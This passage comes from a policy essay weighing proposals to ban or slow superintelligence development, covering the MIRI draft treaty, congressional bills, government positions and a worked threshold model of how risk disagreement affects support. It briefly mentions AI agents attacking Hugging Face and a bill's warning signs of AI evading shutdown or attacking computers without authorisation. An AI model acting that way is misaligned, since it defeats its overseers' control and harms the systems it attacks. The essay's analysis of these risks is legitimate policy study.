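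In their view, keeping powerful AI away from most people fails that test because knowledge of how to build it is already widespread and enforcement would require unprecedented international coordination. Restrictions would also leave the world dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one could affect everybody at once. They would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to limit harm and recover from it. Governments can improve software security, require companies to report incidents and build up their own expertise. Defenders would also have access to AI and could use it to find weaknesses before attackers did.

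Scher and colleagues welcome such defences but doubt that they would be enough. They suggest that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may stay much cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a time. For example, AI may one day help software companies fix every important vulnerability, but an AI system that can exploit those vulnerabilities may arrive sooner.

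The objection about dependence on a few models is weaker against the MIRI treaty than against rules that let selected companies continue, because the treaty would stop everyone from training larger models. The objection about enforcement applies fully. Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that the probabilities are unreliable, but a government that allows development is still betting that the danger is small enough. Resilience is the better policy if AI failures are separate and recoverable, as most technological failures have been, but not if the first serious failure could kill everyone. The two sides disagree about which of these is true.

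### Benefits, power and rivals

Another objection is that a ban would deprive people of new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Scher and colleagues answer that existing models would stay in use and that specialised systems could keep improving. The former British minister Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, similarly wants to restrict only the most powerful models. These replies answer the objection only in part, because the treaty would stop general-purpose models from improving, and those models might make the most important discoveries.

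Critics also fear that the ban would concentrate power. The registers of chips and researchers that help a government enforce the treaty could also help it control its citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this but consider the alternative worse. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed, one to ten people would control the first one and might have unrivalled economic and military power. Their reply assumes that somebody could soon build such a system, and anyone who doubts that will consider the surveillance the greater danger.

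The ban might also help whoever broke it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that countries could detect cheating on a prohibition. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines needed to produce them. But he warns that within a few years better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible.

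Miotti and Hunt add that no country has an interest in AI it cannot control. A government that expects to lose control would find this persuasive, but one that expects to keep control would see a military advantage in building the AI. Its rival would then have to assume it might do so. Disagreement about the risk can therefore create distrust even between governments that would both honour the ban if they were equally worried.

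### What exactly is forbidden

The ban's scope is also unclear. MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft treats anyone who breaks the limits without permission as trying to build it.

A bill in the US Congress shows how hard it is to write a better definition. According to *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong report by HK01, the bill covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most fields, or that could plan to weaken human control or overthrow the US government. It would also prohibit systems with warning signs such as evading shutdown, attacking computers without authorisation or improving themselves recursively. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 arguably showed one of those signs, though few people would call them superintelligent.

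Scher and colleagues defend a wide ban because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about vagueness, but it gives some people more reason to object. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible this century would lose nothing from a ban on superintelligence alone, but could lose a great deal from limits on computing and research, which also stop ordinary AI from improving.

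### Where governments stand

The American government is the clearest obstacle. VOA reports that at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, but also said that "we have to be careful". He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so this was not a considered answer to the MIRI proposal, but it leaves little room for one.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. It would also pause the development of models above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department could review them. Landes stresses in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would end once the reviews were working, while only another act of Congress could lift the ban.

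The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari then called for the party to make a pause and a ban its top priority. But Wiblin notes that Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto, and the Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. He thinks it would be hard to assemble a majority that large without weakening the rules.

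China has said less that directly concerns a ban. Xi Jinping has urged that AI remain under human control, and his government wants the UN to have a central role. Both positions are compatible with banning superintelligence, but also with building it and promising to supervise it. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

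*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 British members of Parliament had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach. Hunt had argued in February that Britain should lead the negotiations, and cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified, as evidence that such agreements are possible. But those countries knew what chemical weapons did and mostly had other weapons to replace them.

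Other governments have asked for less than a ban. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. On Monday, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards.

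Aguirre heads the institute behind the 2025 statement, but his demands that week were also more limited. He wanted licences for AI systems, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement. Individual countries could adopt most of these measures without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

### Slowing down instead

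Dario Amodei proposed an alternative in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate the pace of development, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Slowing down does not require anyone to define superintelligence or decide when a ban should end. People who think AI will be enormously beneficial can support it, because it would delay the benefits only a little. But companies would still have to agree on how fast is too fast, and each would want to be sure that the others had slowed down too. According to Hunt, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if other companies and countries joined in. If every company sets this condition, each can continue while it waits for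 the others.

The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. An extra year could reduce the danger considerably if researchers learn to control AI systems in that time, but it would only postpone the danger if the companies spend the year preparing a larger training run.

### Why the cost makes disagreement matter

The threshold model can show how much the experts' disagreement would affect support for a ban. The example below measures everything in lives and counts only people alive today. Extinction would kill 8 billion people. If the ban halved that risk, a party certain of extinction without the ban would expect it to save 4 billion lives.

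The main loss in the example is medical. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. The lengths of the ban, the medical benefits, and the small burden of the rule in the first row are invented.

The risk estimates are the medians given earlier: 0.12% for the 2023 sceptics, 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for the tournament's AI experts, about 5% for AI researchers and 20% for the worried participants. These groups answered different questions, but for simplicity the example treats all the answers as probabilities of extinction.

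| Assumed measure | Lives it costs | Decision threshold | Groups whose median estimate is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap rule that also halves the risk | 100,000 | 0.0025% | All five |
| 5-year ban, AI would prevent 1 death in 10 | 30 million | 0.75% | AI experts, AI researchers, worried participants |
| 25-year ban, AI would prevent 1 death in 10 | 150 million | 3.75% | AI researchers, worried participants |
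| 25-year ban, AI would prevent 1 death in 4 | 375 million | 9.4% | Worried participants |
| 50-year ban, AI would prevent 1 death in 3 | 1 billion | 25% | None |

With these numbers, disagreement about the risk affects the outcome whenever the ban would lead to the loss of between about 5 million and 800 million lives. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would lead to far fewer lost lives than that, so the same people could all accept it while disagreeing just as much. The loss of life from a long ban on advanced AI could easily fall within the range.

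Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. In the example, a 10% chance is enough to motivate every ban but the last. But the argument works only for governments that accept a figure of about 10%, and the superforecasters' median was below 0.5%.

Values can change the result as much as evidence can. If a government also cares about people not yet born, it might count extinction as a hundred times worse. A delay of 25 years would do those later generations little harm, so the threshold for the third measure would fall from 3.75% to about 0.04%, and even the sceptics would accept the ban.

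But a government that thinks this way also has to count any permanent harm from the ban itself. Suppose it sees a 1% chance that the ban leads to a lasting world dictatorship, which it considers as bad as extinction. The ban would then be worthwhile only if the government put the risk from AI above 2%, however many future people it counted. As with solar geoengineering, two governments could agree on how dangerous the technology is and still disagree about the risks of giving it up.

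A slowdown does less harm than a ban but may also reduce the risk less. If a one-year delay leads to 6 million deaths and removes a twentieth of the risk, the threshold is 1.5%, and the AI experts who would refuse a 25-year ban would accept the delay. If the delay removes only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises to 7.5%, which is higher than for either of the first two bans in the table. A slowdown is therefore a good compromise only if people use the time to reduce the risk enough.

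### Where the danger begins

Another difficulty for the MIRI treaty is that, according to Scher and colleagues, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. This uncertainty would remain even if every government agreed on the overall risk. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups usually cooperated when they knew the tipping point and failed to when they did not.

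The same thing could happen with computing limits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the danger begins somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ operations, and that each tenfold range is equally likely to contain the danger point. A country that doubles its computing from 10²⁴ operations has about a 7.5% chance of passing that point. If two rival countries would each lose 1,000 units when either passed it, the doubling gives each an expected loss of 75. If the larger model is worth 100 to the country that trains it, that country can expect to gain 25, although the two together lose 50. If both knew that the danger began at exactly 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, neither would double its computing, because it would lose 1,000 to gain 100.

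A treaty can set a precise limit even if no one knows where the danger begins, and both countries then know what counts as a violation and can check for it. Finke prefers computing limits to limits on what AI can do partly for that reason. But the groups in the experiment also proposed precise targets, and most players who did not know the tipping point gave less than they had pledged. They could see that falling slightly short would increase the risk only a little. Likewise, a country would know that training a model with 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations would probably not cause a catastrophe.

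The other parties would therefore have to provide the deterrent that a known danger point provides by itself. In the example, a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 60 units would be enough, because they would raise the country's expected loss from 75 to 105, just above its gain of 100.

The less a government believes in the danger, the more severely the others must be willing to punish it to deter it from taking the extra step, and the less likely it is to have signed a treaty that lets them. Suppose one government thinks there is only a one in ten chance that any model in this range is dangerous. It expects to lose 7.5 from the extra step, so with the same chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than 185 to stop it.

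The right limit would also change over time. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations five years from now would be as capable as one trained with 243 times as many today. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which the treaty requires monitoring. The ban on research should slow this progress, but Scher and colleagues expect some to continue.

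The proposed treaty would let the head of its technical body lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. Keeping the lower limit after that would require approval from both the United States and China. The members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could tighten their limits by a two-thirds vote, even if a large producer objected. Under the proposed treaty, one sceptical government could refuse by pointing to five years without a catastrophe, and the old limit would stay in force even as it protected people less each year.
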